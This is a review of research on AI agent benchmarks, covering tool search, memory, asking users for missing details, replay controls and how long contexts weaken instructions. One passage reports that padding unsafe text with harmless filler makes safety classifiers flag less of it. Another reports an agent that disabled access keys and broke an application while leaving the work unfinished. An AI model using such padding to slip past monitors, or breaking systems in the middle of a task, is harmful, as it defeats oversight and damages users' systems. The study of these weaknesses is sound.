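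The quality of the search results also mattered. When the testers used a better model to match queries to tool descriptions, GPT-4.1's score rose from 37.1 to 41.4, closing about 45 percent of its gap. This agrees fairly well with the error analysis, in which wrong or missing tools account for 11 of the 24 failures. An agent with better results may also need fewer searches, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of better results from the effect of fewer searches. Still, at most about five points of the gap could come from other causes, including any harm to GPT-4.1's ability to follow instructions.

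### Why the gap depends on the model

GPT-5 completed 78 tasks with the given tools and 74 when it had to find them, a gap of only four. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model from the same family, completed 68 and 40. The two models' scores were about 5 points apart with the given tools and 20 points apart when they had to find their own. When it had to find its tools, GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than it had with the browser. ItinBench showed the same pattern in travel planning, where only the smallest open model did much worse when it had to search.

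Models that did more extra work when searching do not seem to have lost more points. This is some evidence against the explanation that stronger models lose less because they have more capacity to spare for searching. The cost of a run is a rough guide to the work done, since it depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. Searching raised the cost by 28 or 29 percent for GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, but their gaps were 2.1, 5.2 and 7.6 points. Claude Opus 4.1 cost only 2 percent more to run and took slightly fewer steps when it searched, but it lost 8.6 points. Its reasoning mode was off because of a software incompatibility, which may have contributed to the loss.

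Skill at searching seems to explain more. GPT-5-mini found only a third of the tools on the testers' lists, the lowest share of any model, and had the largest gap. GPT-4.1 found the second-lowest share and had the second-largest gap. The lists include some tools that a task doesn't need, so an agent can succeed without finding them all. GPT-5 wrote the longest queries, and its tool calls failed least often. When it found a messaging tool that required a username, it immediately looked for another tool to supply it. GPT-4.1 often made the call anyway and began looking only after an error message. With a better search engine, GPT-5-mini's score fell by one or two points.

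Claude Opus 4.1 doesn't fit this account either. It found the largest share of the listed tools and had the best score when given them, but its gap was slightly above average. Neither a model's capability nor the number of right tools it finds fully explains the gap.

GPT-5's gap might not stay small on harder tasks. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also tested agents on 17 tasks in Azure, where the agents had to find their own tools. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 each completed nine of the ten simple tasks but only one of the seven complex ones. One complex task was to turn off access by secret key and update everything that relied on it. GPT-5 turned off the keys but left the application's code unchanged, which broke the application. In its final summary, it recommended updating the code, so it had recognised that the work was unfinished. The published results include no Azure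 runs with the tools supplied, so we can't tell how much searching contributed to these failures. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may well search better.

### Remembering what the user wants

An assistant that works for the same person over months has to recall what that person told it. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built PraxisMemBench to test this in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*. Its test set follows 20 fictional users through 25 sessions each. In a typical session, an agent running Alibaba's model Qwen3.7-Plus completes a task in an application such as email, shopping or travel booking. Most tasks depend on both facts about the user and a procedure the user explained earlier. In one, the user asks the agent to change how she pays for an order. The agent should recall which kind of account suits her work, and that she wants it to check the order's status before changing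 anything.

The benchmark has two settings. In the scheduled setting, most memory systems search their stored notes at fixed points, using the user's request as the query, and add the results to the agent's context. In the autonomous setting, the agent decides whether to search its memory and what to look for, and the user's requests leave more unstated. A session counts as a success if the agent scores at least 75 percent on each kind of memory the task needs. The table shows success rates for some of the systems, first in the scheduled setting and then in the autonomous one. "Saved output" tasks require the agent to produce a file or a record in an application.

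| Source of memories | Tool tasks (%) | Saved output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact memories supplied by testers | 83.9 → 82.9 | 77.4 → 74.2 |
| Recent history kept in context | 21.5 → 16.7 | 30.3 → 10.3 |
| Hermes | 26.3 → 10.4 | 23.2 → 10.3 |
| MemOS | 19.1 → 8.3 | 18.2 → 12.8 |
| OpenClaw | 15.1 → 6.3 | 8.4 → 20.5 |
| PraxisMem | 37.9 → 23.0 | 31.3 → 31.6 |

The drop for Hermes, from 26.34 to 10.42 percent, is weak evidence that making an agent fetch its own memories hurts performance, because Hermes is agent software that uses its own built-in memory in both settings. The main difference between the settings for Hermes was the requests. MemOS is a better example of the intended comparison, since it searched at fixed points in one setting and only when the agent asked in the other.

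Across five memory systems, including MemOS but not Hermes, agents searched their memory at least once in only 57.3 percent of autonomous sessions. In the rest, they worked without looking up anything the user had told them before. The hypothesis can't explain these failures, because an agent that doesn't search its memory can't be overloaded by the search.

When the testers supplied the right memories, agents handled the vaguer requests almost as well as the fuller ones, which also suggests that vague requests do harm mainly by making the right memories harder to find. Agents that kept recent history in their context also did worse in the autonomous setting, even though they did not search a memory. That history was incomplete because a user's full history averaged about 664,000 tokens and the context held only 128,000.

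Even the size of the drop is uncertain. Hermes's success rates on tool tasks are consistent with 54 successes in 205 scheduled sessions and 5 in 48 autonomous ones, so the autonomous rate is probably based on far fewer sessions. On tasks with saved output, seven of the twelve memory systems did better in the autonomous setting. OpenClaw's rate more than doubled, though its autonomous rate corresponds to only 8 successes in 39 sessions.

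Agents can also retrieve relevant memories and still fail. Qin and colleagues examined 275 failed sessions of a system that stores facts about the user separately from procedures. In 130 of them, the main problem was that the system had retrieved both kinds of memory without the connection between them. One user wanted a brief based on her recent emails. The system returned instructions for writing the brief and several notes about work she had delegated, but nothing showing that one particular email settled who should do the next revision. Nine of the first twenty memories about the user were near copies of the request. A missing connection is closer to a reasoning failure than a missing fact is, but the agent also had to work from badly chosen material.

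### Asking instead of guessing

Sometimes only the user has the missing information. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 130 tasks in a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The agents work for a fictional user, Jordan Avery, and have a log of 3,051 things he has done on his phone. Each request leaves out details that an agent must infer from the log or ask him for. If Avery asks for a table at his usual restaurant tomorrow, the log shows which restaurant he means, but only he can give the time and the number of guests.

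In the main runs, every agent had the full log in its context, so these runs resemble a supplied-information condition with no autonomous condition for comparison. The seven agents completed between 77.5 and 91.6 percent of the required actions, such as making a booking, but fully succeeded on only 26.2 to 47.7 percent of tasks. Claude Opus 5 did best on both measures.

These two ranges exaggerate how badly agents follow preferences, because a full success requires an agent to meet every criterion, and a task has about five on average. If Claude Opus 5 had met every kind of criterion as often as it met those for actions (91.6 percent), with independent failures, it would have fully succeeded on about 65 percent of tasks. It is fairer to compare its score for actions with its score for choices that depend on the user (69.4 percent). It got 76.3 percent of those choices right when the answer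 was in the log and 51.3 percent when it had to ask.

Most agents rarely asked the user anything. Claude Opus 5 asked the most, at 0.35 times per task, and obtained 44.2 percent of the details that only the user knew. In some failed runs, the agent did not recognize that it had a choice to make. One agent booked a round trip on the dates the app had already filled in. In others, the agent recognized that a detail was missing and guessed. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its written reasoning but then chose an answer itself.

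When Ning and colleagues had agents look for missing details and ask about them before starting, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2 to 53.8 percent. Its score on details that only the user knew rose from 41.5 to 82.0 percent, while its scores for actions and for inferences from the log each fell by about one point or less. This extra information gathering therefore did almost no harm to the rest of the task, but it involved only about 1.4 rounds of questions per task, compared with the dozens of searches that some agents make on travel tasks. More of the questions were also unnecessary, which wastes the user's time.

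Another experiment varied how much of the log the agent could see. With no log, Qwen3.8-27B got about 35 percent of the inferable choices right. With the 50 events most relevant to the request, it got 63 percent right, and the full log didn't improve on that. As the agent saw more of the log, it also became less likely to ask for details that the log didn't contain. Giving an agent more information can therefore make it worse at noticing what is missing, even when it doesn't have to search.

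Shopping agents face a similar problem, because shoppers often don't mention everything they need. The payments company Visa (2026) tested 22 models on 15 shopping scenarios in November, with another AI agent playing the customer. In one scenario the customer wanted a television and mentioned a relative's favourite brand, but said nothing about the budget or the features the family needed until the shopping agent asked. To pass, an agent had to uncover every requirement and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if none was suitable.

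The models passed 57.2 percent of their attempts. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that versions of Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse did best, at 82 percent, while a Claude agent passed 76 percent and an OpenAI agent 64 percent. In 54 percent of failed attempts, the agent bought something anyway. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2 percent of attempts, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4 percent. Part of this difference comes from the test's design, since an agent that misses a requirement fails even if it happens to choose a suitable product. Because no agent started with the full list of requirements, the results don't show how often an agent would buy the wrong television after learning exactly what the customer wanted.

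Visa repeated its runs, which most of the tests above did not. Each model tried each scenario three times and passed all three attempts in 34.2 percent of cases. About 40 percent of the successful attempts therefore came from a model that failed the same scenario at least once. GPT-4.1 completed 24 tasks with the given tools that it failed when it had to search. If office agents are anywhere near as inconsistent, a single success on each of those tasks is weak evidence that it could do them reliably.

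## Separating the cost of searching from what the search found

An agent that has to search for facts may end up with worse ones than a model that is given them. Its context is also longer and messier, and it has already used some of its permitted steps. A raw performance gap between the two, such as the 34 points in TravelPlanner or the 8.4 points in TheMCPCompany, doesn't show which of these differences caused it.

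Reading the failed runs doesn't settle the question either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label assigned to a finished run can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. They cite a list of 14 failure types in which one type, poor verification, also appeared often in successful runs. They propose freezing a run partway through, changing only the history the agent can read, and letting it continue. The same approach can divide a search gap into parts.

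### Four conditions

Suppose testers give one model the same requests under four conditions. The scores in the table are invented and show the percentage of plans that meet every constraint.

| Condition | What the model receives with the request | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Facts that the testers chose | 70 |
| B | Facts that the agent found, as a clean list | 66 |
| C | The full transcript of the agent's search, in a fresh call that asks for a plan | 58 |
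| D | Search tools, so that it has to find the facts itself | 50 |

B and C are both replay controls. For the trip to Appleton described earlier, the clean list in B would contain the two flights, 14 places to stay, 20 sights and 36 restaurants. The transcript in C would add the three failed distance searches, the wording of every tool call and the agent's reasoning between calls.

The search gap is then the sum of three differences:

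$$A - D = \underbrace{(A - B)}_{\text{quality of findings}} + \underbrace{(B - C)}_{\text{length and clutter}} + \underbrace{(C - D)}_{\text{search process}}$$

$$70 - 50 = 4 + 8 + 8 = 20$$

The 20-point gap between A and D has three parts, which testers who ran only those two conditions would report as a single effect of searching. The agent loses 4 points because it found worse material than the testers would have supplied, and another 8 because a transcript is harder to plan from than a clean list of the same facts, whoever did the searching. Only the last 8 points depend on the model having carried out the search itself. A better search engine would mainly reduce the first part of the gap, and tidier notes would mainly reduce the second.

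The three differences add up to the gap whatever the scores are, so the fact that they do is not evidence of anything. Some of the differences can be negative, for example if the agent finds more suitable hotels than the testers chose. The size of each difference can also depend on the order of the steps. Here the testers measure the effect of clutter using the agent's findings, and might get a different figure if they added the same clutter to their own curated facts.

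Detecting differences this small also takes many requests. With 100 requests per condition, the standard error of the difference between 58 and 50 percent is about 7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 4 points takes about 310 requests per condition, or fewer if results on the same request tend to agree across conditions.

To measure how much the evidence affects accuracy, a comparison must keep everything else the same, including the model. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that search agents answered 59.5 percent of questions correctly, and that accuracy rose to 87.5 percent when the right evidence was supplied. But the test with supplied evidence also used a different model, GPT-4o, to read it, so the 28-point gain combines the effects of better evidence and a different model.

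The travel benchmarks TravelPlanner and ItinBench use a separate planner, so their searching condition is already close to B. Apart from runs that ended before the planner started, their gaps mostly measure the quality of what the agent found.

### Why a language model doesn't tire

A person who has compared hotels all afternoon may plan badly because they are tired. A standard language model has nothing that could tire in this way. It calculates the probability of each possible next token from the tokens in its context and its weights, the numbers fixed during training:

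$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t;\, \theta)$$

The weights *θ* don't change while the agent works. The model stores intermediate results to save time, but it would compute the same results again from the same tokens. So a model that has just made forty searches and a fresh copy that reads an exact record of them will assign the same probabilities to the next token, apart from small rounding differences. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) makes the related point that reading a hundred search results uses an agent's tokens but doesn't make it impatient.

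Earlier searching can therefore affect the plan only through the text left in or removed from the context, the remaining tokens and steps, and the choices the agent has already made. If C reproduced the agent's context exactly, and both models then had to write a plan, they would do equally well on average. Any difference between C and D must come from something the fresh call doesn't share with the agent.

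The agent may have lost text that the full transcript still contains. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) tested agents whose older context had been cut. Restoring information that the agent could have looked up again raised task completion from 66 to 80 percent and reduced tool calls from 72.9 to 35.8. Restoring information that no query could recover raised completion by 12 points but barely changed the number of calls. An agent that loses a traveller's wish for a slow pace, for example, can't find it in a hotel database and will probably plan without it unless it asks the user.

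The agent may also run out of steps. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave search agents a passage containing the decisive evidence before they started. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano still used up all its searches and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs. A fresh call that has no search tools and only has to answer can't fail this way. These 19 failures are a real drawback of letting the model control the search, but they happened because it didn't stop searching. They don't show that searching had weakened its reasoning.

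An agent's earlier choices can also do harm. In another experiment, Pagadala and colleagues switched off search and gave models passages that contained the answer. They compared runs on the same passages with and without an earlier message in which the model confidently gave its own wrong answer. That message lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points. An agent that settles on a hotel too early might be misled in a similar way. But a fresh call would also read that early choice in the transcript, so most of the harm would show up as a difference between B and C.

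Some choices have effects outside the transcript. If an agent has already booked a flight, a fresh planner that is free to choose another has an easier task. Testers can avoid this by restoring the state of the outside programs, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that this is easy to get wrong. They saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then continued each one with a fixed program instead of a model. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5 percent of calls failed, and in 20 when 20 percent did. The saved states left out the random number generator's position, which determined when a tool would fail. The final grades were the same in every case, so the error might not affect a benchmark score. The problem doesn't arise if the fresh call only has to write a plan.

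A copied transcript can differ from the agent's own context even when the words are the same, because chat models read text under labels that mark it as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a wrong claim into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the claim word for word under another label, such as a user message or a stored memory. This raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points in the ten of twelve settings where the effect was statistically significant. The final answers didn't generally improve, because models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. Testers who paste a whole transcript into a user message may change how the model treats its earlier mistakes. They should keep the original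 labels and not repeat the user's request after the transcript, since the agent had no such reminder.

### What this leaves of "cognitive load"

Xu and colleagues blame "cognitive load" for the lost preferences in VeriTrip. The phrase makes sense for a language model if it describes how hard a text is to use at the moment of planning, but not if it implies that earlier work has tired the model.

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, use "cognitive load" in the defensible sense, borrowing psychology's distinction between intrinsic load, which comes from the task's difficulty, and extraneous load, which comes from how the task is presented. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, changing only how each problem was presented. The models solved 89.5 percent of the target problems when the steps of several maths problems were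 in order, but 55.1 percent when the steps of different problems were mixed together, although the prompt contained the same information.

Gupta and colleagues also trained a small classifier to estimate extraneous load from a model's internal activity as it reads the prompt, before it writes anything. Load in this sense therefore can't be the result of earlier effort. It depends on both the text and the model, and in the four conditions it would appear mainly as the difference between a clean list and a transcript.

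*Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) borrows further terms from psychology. "Context saturation" is a build-up of information that overwhelms the model's working memory, and "attentional residue" is interference from earlier topics. Both terms also describe effects of text in the context.

"Fatigue" is more misleading. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, use it for the way a model's output can degrade as it writes a long text. They studied nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and defined a Fatigue Index for each token *t*:

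$$FI_t = 0.40\,\phi_A(A_t) + 0.35\,\phi_E(E_t) + 0.25\,\phi_D(D_t)$$

Here *A* is the model's attention to the start of the prompt, *E* is its uncertainty about the next token, and *D* is how far its internal state has moved from where it was at the end of the prompt. The functions *φ* convert these to a common scale on which higher values are worse. The index predicts declining output well, so it may be useful as a warning.

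But the index doesn't require the model to have done much work. When Marwah and colleagues lengthened a prompt to about 1,450 tokens with neutral filler, attention to the start of the prompt was close to zero from the beginning. With about 190 tokens, it stayed much higher. The model had done no searching or planning in either case. The index also depends on where testers decide the prompt ends. If they passed everything written so far to a fresh copy of the model as its prompt, *D* would start again from zero, even though the copy would predict the same next token as the original.

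### A replay control in which searching helped

*AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a replay control on a different kind of task, proposing a scientific hypothesis. In the static condition, a model reads the titles and abstracts of papers the testers chose and writes a hypothesis of 80 to 150 words. In the active condition, it receives only the name of a research field and can call a paper-search tool up to ten times. In the replay condition, it reads papers its own agent found, in the same format as in the static condition. Three language models score each hypothesis from 1 to 10 for originality, impact, feasibility, clarity and specificity, with the most weight on originality.

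The replay control covered 28 models and 10 research fields.

| Condition | Closest match above | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Static: testers choose the papers | A | 4.72 |
| Replay: the model reads papers its agent found | B | 4.80 |
| Active: the agent searches | D | 5.06 |

Agents scored about a third of a point higher when they searched, so the search gap here is negative. The papers themselves made almost no difference, and the 0.08-point advantage of replay over static could easily be chance. The advantage of active over replay was 0.26 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.37. Mo and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from deciding what to read over several turns. If searching reduced agents' general ability to reason, they should have done worse in the active condition than in replay.

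The replay condition may have been too weak, however. It included only the first ten papers the agent came across. If each search returned five papers, all ten would come from the first two searches, and the fresh model would never see what the agent found after refining its queries. Part of the 0.26 points may therefore reflect the agent's better information. Also, with the models' reasoning modes switched off, an active agent could still develop an idea over several turns, while a model in the replay condition had to write its hypothesis in a single pass. Giving the replay model the full transcript, as in C, and the same opportunity to reason would separate these explanations.

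The benefit of searching also varied between models. Across all 40 fields that Mo and colleagues scored in depth, the quarter of the 28 models with the lowest static scores lost an average of 0.18 points when they searched, while the highest-scoring quarter gained 0.76. But several newer models, which were not in the replay control, gained little or nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.90 in the static condition and 6.88 in the active one, and Claude Opus 5 gained 0.25. Mo and colleagues can't tell whether searching no longer helps these models or whether the scoring leaves little room for improvement.

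The result transfers only partly to travel planning or office work. It is evidence against the broad claim that searching leaves a model less able to think. But it provides little evidence about whether an agent forgets a budget or a vegetarian diet, because the task has no user requirements to remember, only the name of a field and a few formatting rules. The improvements were in feasibility, clarity, specificity and, to a lesser extent, impact. A search could easily make a proposal more specific while also making the agent more likely to miss a constraint.

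The facts also matter less in this task. When Mo and colleagues gave models neither papers nor search tools, the models scored 4.82, about the same as with the testers' papers. A model can produce a reasonable hypothesis from memory, but not the price of a room on 19 March. Missing information, a large part of the problem in travel planning, therefore had little chance to lower the scores here.

### The missing test for user constraints

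No one seems to have published a test that uses a replay control and scores how well the plans meet a user's constraints. Newer work on travel planning, such as *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), still uses TravelPlanner's two modes. Several other experiments cover parts of the comparison.

The closest experiment on preferences is in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025), which tested agents that act in a physical or simulated space and have memories of their user. The testers always supplied the memory that the agent needed, then varied how many other memories came with it. Every model did worse as the number grew. The agents relied more on common sense and less on what they knew about the user's habits. This resembles the difference between B and C. It shows that extra material can make agents worse at applying preferences even when they don't have to search for anything,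 but it can't show whether searching does further harm.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with missing values that a model has to ask for. Its "constraints" are the rules of a problem, such as the logical relations between facts, not a user's wishes. On the logic problems, models answered correctly when they received all the missing values, so their failures came from not asking for enough. Huang and colleagues also gave different models the same finished dialogue from a game of Twenty Questions and found that stronger models guessed the answer more often. This is close to C, but it compares different models. Testing the hypothesis would require comparing the same model when it reads the dialogue and when it has asked the questions itself.

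Huang and colleagues also found that on medical problems, models gave fewer correct answers when they asked questions in the wrong order, even if they obtained everything they needed. Asking in the wrong order may itself cause errors, though models may also tend to do it on cases they find difficult. Comparing B with C on these problems would help to show whether the order itself does harm, because a transcript preserves the order of the questions and a clean list doesn't have to.

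Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested instructions under a similar set of conditions. A simulated user gives a model either a complete instruction or the same instruction in pieces over several turns. In another condition, the model receives all the pieces in one message, which tests whether the rewording itself lowers performance. Another repeats all the pieces at the end of the conversation. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 90 percent with the complete instruction and 65 percent when it arrived in pieces. Models often proposed a solution too early and then relied on it too much.

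Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, report that accuracy can fall by up to 65 percent when information arrives over several turns, although all of it is still in the context. A gradual build-up of text can therefore reduce accuracy without any searching. However, the user's requirements arrive in pieces in these experiments, whereas in the travel tests the agent usually has the whole request from the start and only the facts arrive gradually.

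Running the missing conditions would take fairly little extra work for benchmarks that keep records of their agents' runs. VeriTrip's testers, for example, could turn each agent's record into a clean list and a full transcript without any new searches. Each version would need only one more call to the same model. The testers could then count only the preferences that could be met with what the agent found, so that a plan wouldn't lose points for leaving out a restaurant the agent never found.

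## Long contexts: how search results weaken earlier instructions

When an agent searches, its context is soon mostly text the user didn't write. This could make the agent worse at following instructions even if it can still plan as well as before. The model might make less use of instructions that are still in the context, or the software around it might replace them with a summary that omits them.

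### How a model divides its attention

A language model draws on earlier tokens through attention, which many separate units called heads carry out in each layer of the model. A head computes a list of numbers called a query from the current token and compares it with a key, a similar list computed from each token in the context. A closer match gives a higher score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

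$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

Here *q* is the query, *k<sub>i</sub>* is the key of token *i*, *d* is the length of these lists and *n* is the number of tokens in the context. The head outputs an average of information from all the tokens, using these weights. The weights always add up to one, so every token that a search adds slightly reduces the weight of the others, an effect researchers call attention dilution.

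Suppose the user's instructions take up 200 tokens and one head gives every token the same score. In a context of 2,000 tokens, the instructions get 10 percent of the weight. Once search results have lengthened the context to 50,000 tokens, they get 0.4 percent. If each instruction token instead scores Δ higher than every other token, the instructions' share is

$$\frac{200\,e^{\Delta}}{200\,e^{\Delta} + 49{,}800}$$

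The share returns to 10 percent when Δ is about 3.3, which gives each instruction token about 28 times the weight of any other token. Every further tenfold increase in length raises the necessary advantage by about 2.3. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the general rule that the advantage must grow with the logarithm of context length.

The kind of text matters as well as the amount. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that the attention weight on a token shrinks towards zero as the context grows, if a constant fraction of the context scores nearly as high as that token. Search results about hotel prices may well score nearly as high as the user's words about a budget, whereas unrelated text probably wouldn't. Some of the weight also goes to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content, often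 at the start of the context. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that losing half the weight to sinks does more harm in a long context, where each useful token already has a smaller share.

Real models may behave differently from the head in this example. Training can produce much larger differences in score. With a score advantage of 10, the instructions' share would fall only from 99.96 to 98.9 percent as the context grew from 2,000 to 50,000 tokens. A model also has many heads, and dilution in one doesn't prevent another from picking out the instructions. And if the model repeats the budget in its own reasoning, it can later use that recent copy.

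Some designs counter dilution by multiplying attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context's length. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that this raised an experimental model's success at finding one hidden fact among 64,000 tokens from 1 to 100 percent. On a harder task, tracing a value through a chain of variables, the model's score rose from 0 to 21 percent. With the same adjustment, it had scored only 19 percent at 16,000 tokens, so the adjustment removed the decline with length but left the model bad at the task. Other designs give irrelevant tokens no weight. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a model that ranks the documents in its context partway through its layers and lets later layers attend only to the top 256.

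Dilution seems to change how some models behave. *LongGuard* (2026) examines six safety classifiers, models that label a text as safe or unsafe. When the researchers added harmless filler to unsafe texts, lengthening them from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the classifiers attended less to the unsafe passage, favoured the "unsafe" label less and flagged fewer of the texts. These changes were correlated even after controlling for length. When the researchers lengthened the texts by repeating the unsafe passage instead, none of the three measures showed a general decline. This is good evidence for dilution in classifiers, but noticing a passage once is different from applying an instruction throughout a plan, as an agent must.

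### Length without distraction

Early research on long contexts focused on where information appeared in the prompt. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that models used information least well when it was in the middle of a long prompt, an effect they called "lost in the middle". The user's request is usually near the top of an agent's context, which is one of the better places for it, so the effect is a greater concern for requirements the user adds halfway through a task.

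Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a longer context hurts a model's performance even when the model can find everything it needs. They split short problems into the facts and the question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays in between, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2 percent.

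The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, and then with masked tokens that the model couldn't attend to. The table shows accuracy on the original short problems and with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Add three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
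| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

Dilution can't explain these drops, because masked tokens get no weight. The distance between the facts and the question changed, and Du and colleagues connect the result to earlier work suggesting that training leaves models worse at handling large distances. Accuracy also fell, by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, when they put 30,000 blank spaces before the facts, which kept the facts next to the question. Distance therefore isn't the whole explanation, and the spaces could have diluted attention in that test. A long context seems to reduce accuracy in more than one way, at least in small models.

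Larger models' scores fell less. With 30,000 spaces between the facts and the question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, about 3 on programming, 1 on multiple-choice questions and none on adding numbers. Gemini 2.0 lost less than 4 points on any task and gained about 6 on mathematics. The results for Anthropic's Claude include a drop of 68 points on multiple-choice questions, but they are hard to interpret because two of the four rows of figures are identical, which suggests a copying error.

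These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may lose even less. In these problems the model reads the question last, whereas an agent reads the request first and then has to apply it to facts that arrive later. The experiments show that length can weaken reasoning on its own, but they don't measure how well models keep to a user's constraints.

### The question's fading influence on a plan

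A study of planning looked more directly at the user's request. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, measured how much each part of a prompt affected each part of a plan. They replaced one part of the prompt, such as the user's question, with an empty token and checked how much less likely the model became to write the same plan. The attribution score of prompt part *i* for plan element *j* is

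$$S_{i,j} = P(y_j \mid X, Y_{1:j-1}) - P(y_j \mid \hat{X}_i, Y_{1:j-1})$$

where *X* is the full prompt, *X̂<sub>i</sub>* is the prompt without part *i*, *y<sub>j</sub>* is the next element of the plan and *Y*<sub>1:j−1</sub> is the plan so far. A score near zero means that the model would have written much the same thing without that part of the prompt.

Xie and colleagues tested open models on TravelPlanner and on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order. In both, the question's score fell as the plan went on, and the models failed more often on longer plans. The researchers conclude that the models lose track of the goal. The details of the options also had little effect, with cuisine the main exception. For example, removing a chosen hotel's price from the prompt barely changed how likely the model was to choose that hotel.

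The fading occurred in TravelPlanner's sole-planning runs, in which the model receives all the information at the start, so search results did not cause it. Only the plan grew longer during these runs. This suggests that a model can drift away from a request simply by writing a long answer. If so, the drift would occur with or without searching, and it would contribute to the search gap only if searching made it worse.

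The falling score may also exaggerate the problem. When the researchers remove the question, the model still has the plan so far, which reflects much of what the user asked for. By the third day of an itinerary, the earlier days reveal the destination and price level, so the model could continue sensibly without the question. But a low score doesn't prove that a part of the prompt is unimportant. The rules of Blocksworld accounted for less than a quarter of the maximum score in every model, yet removing them cut the share of puzzles Llama 3.1 70B solved from 38.8 to 9.8 percent.

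### Prohibitions and requirements

Long contexts may not weaken all instructions equally. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, compared rules that forbid something with rules that require something in 4,416 trials on 12 models. In each trial, an agent helps a software team find out why a web application has failed. On the second turn, it reads a policy file with eight formatting rules. After a total of 5 to 25 turns, the agent has to write a detailed report on the incident, which a program checks against the rules.

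Mistral Large 3 had the clearest decline. The table shows how often its reports followed each rule, with 30 trials per conversation length.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit marker | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
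| No headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage's main finding is that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73 percent at turn 5 to 33 percent at turn 16, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100 percent. The fall comes from a single rule, the ban on bullet points. Compliance with the ban on code blocks also weakened, but models continued to follow the other three prohibitions fairly well. Models often use bullet points and code blocks in technical reports, so the decline may have more to do with strong habits than with prohibitions in general.

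Results also differed between models. Gamage recorded compliance with each rule for only four of the 12 models. Qwen 3.5 followed the bullet-point rule in 60 percent of trials at turn 5 and 10 percent at turn 25, but it also omitted the required audit marker in more than half of its reports from the start. Nemotron 120B's compliance was erratic and improved as the conversation went on. Gemma 4 31B followed every rule at every length. Across all 12 models, the share of trials with at least one broken rule was higher at turn 25 than at turn 5 for seven, lower for three and unchanged for two.

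Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution, but he couldn't measure attention in models that he accessed through commercial services. He also suggests that the model may be copying its earlier responses. A model that has included the incident number in every response has many recent examples to copy, while following a ban on bullet points leaves no visible example. Once the model uses bullet points, those become examples too. This explanation also fits the data, and it doesn't require attention to the policy file to decline.

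To test whether length was responsible, Gamage repeated the trials with 20 extra tool definitions in the context. The definitions described jobs such as deploying software to a cloud service and added about 10,000 tokens. At turn 5, Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point rule was 60 percent without them and 10 percent with them. For two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, he ran a version with 20 definitions that were slightly longer but described only neutral monitoring tools.

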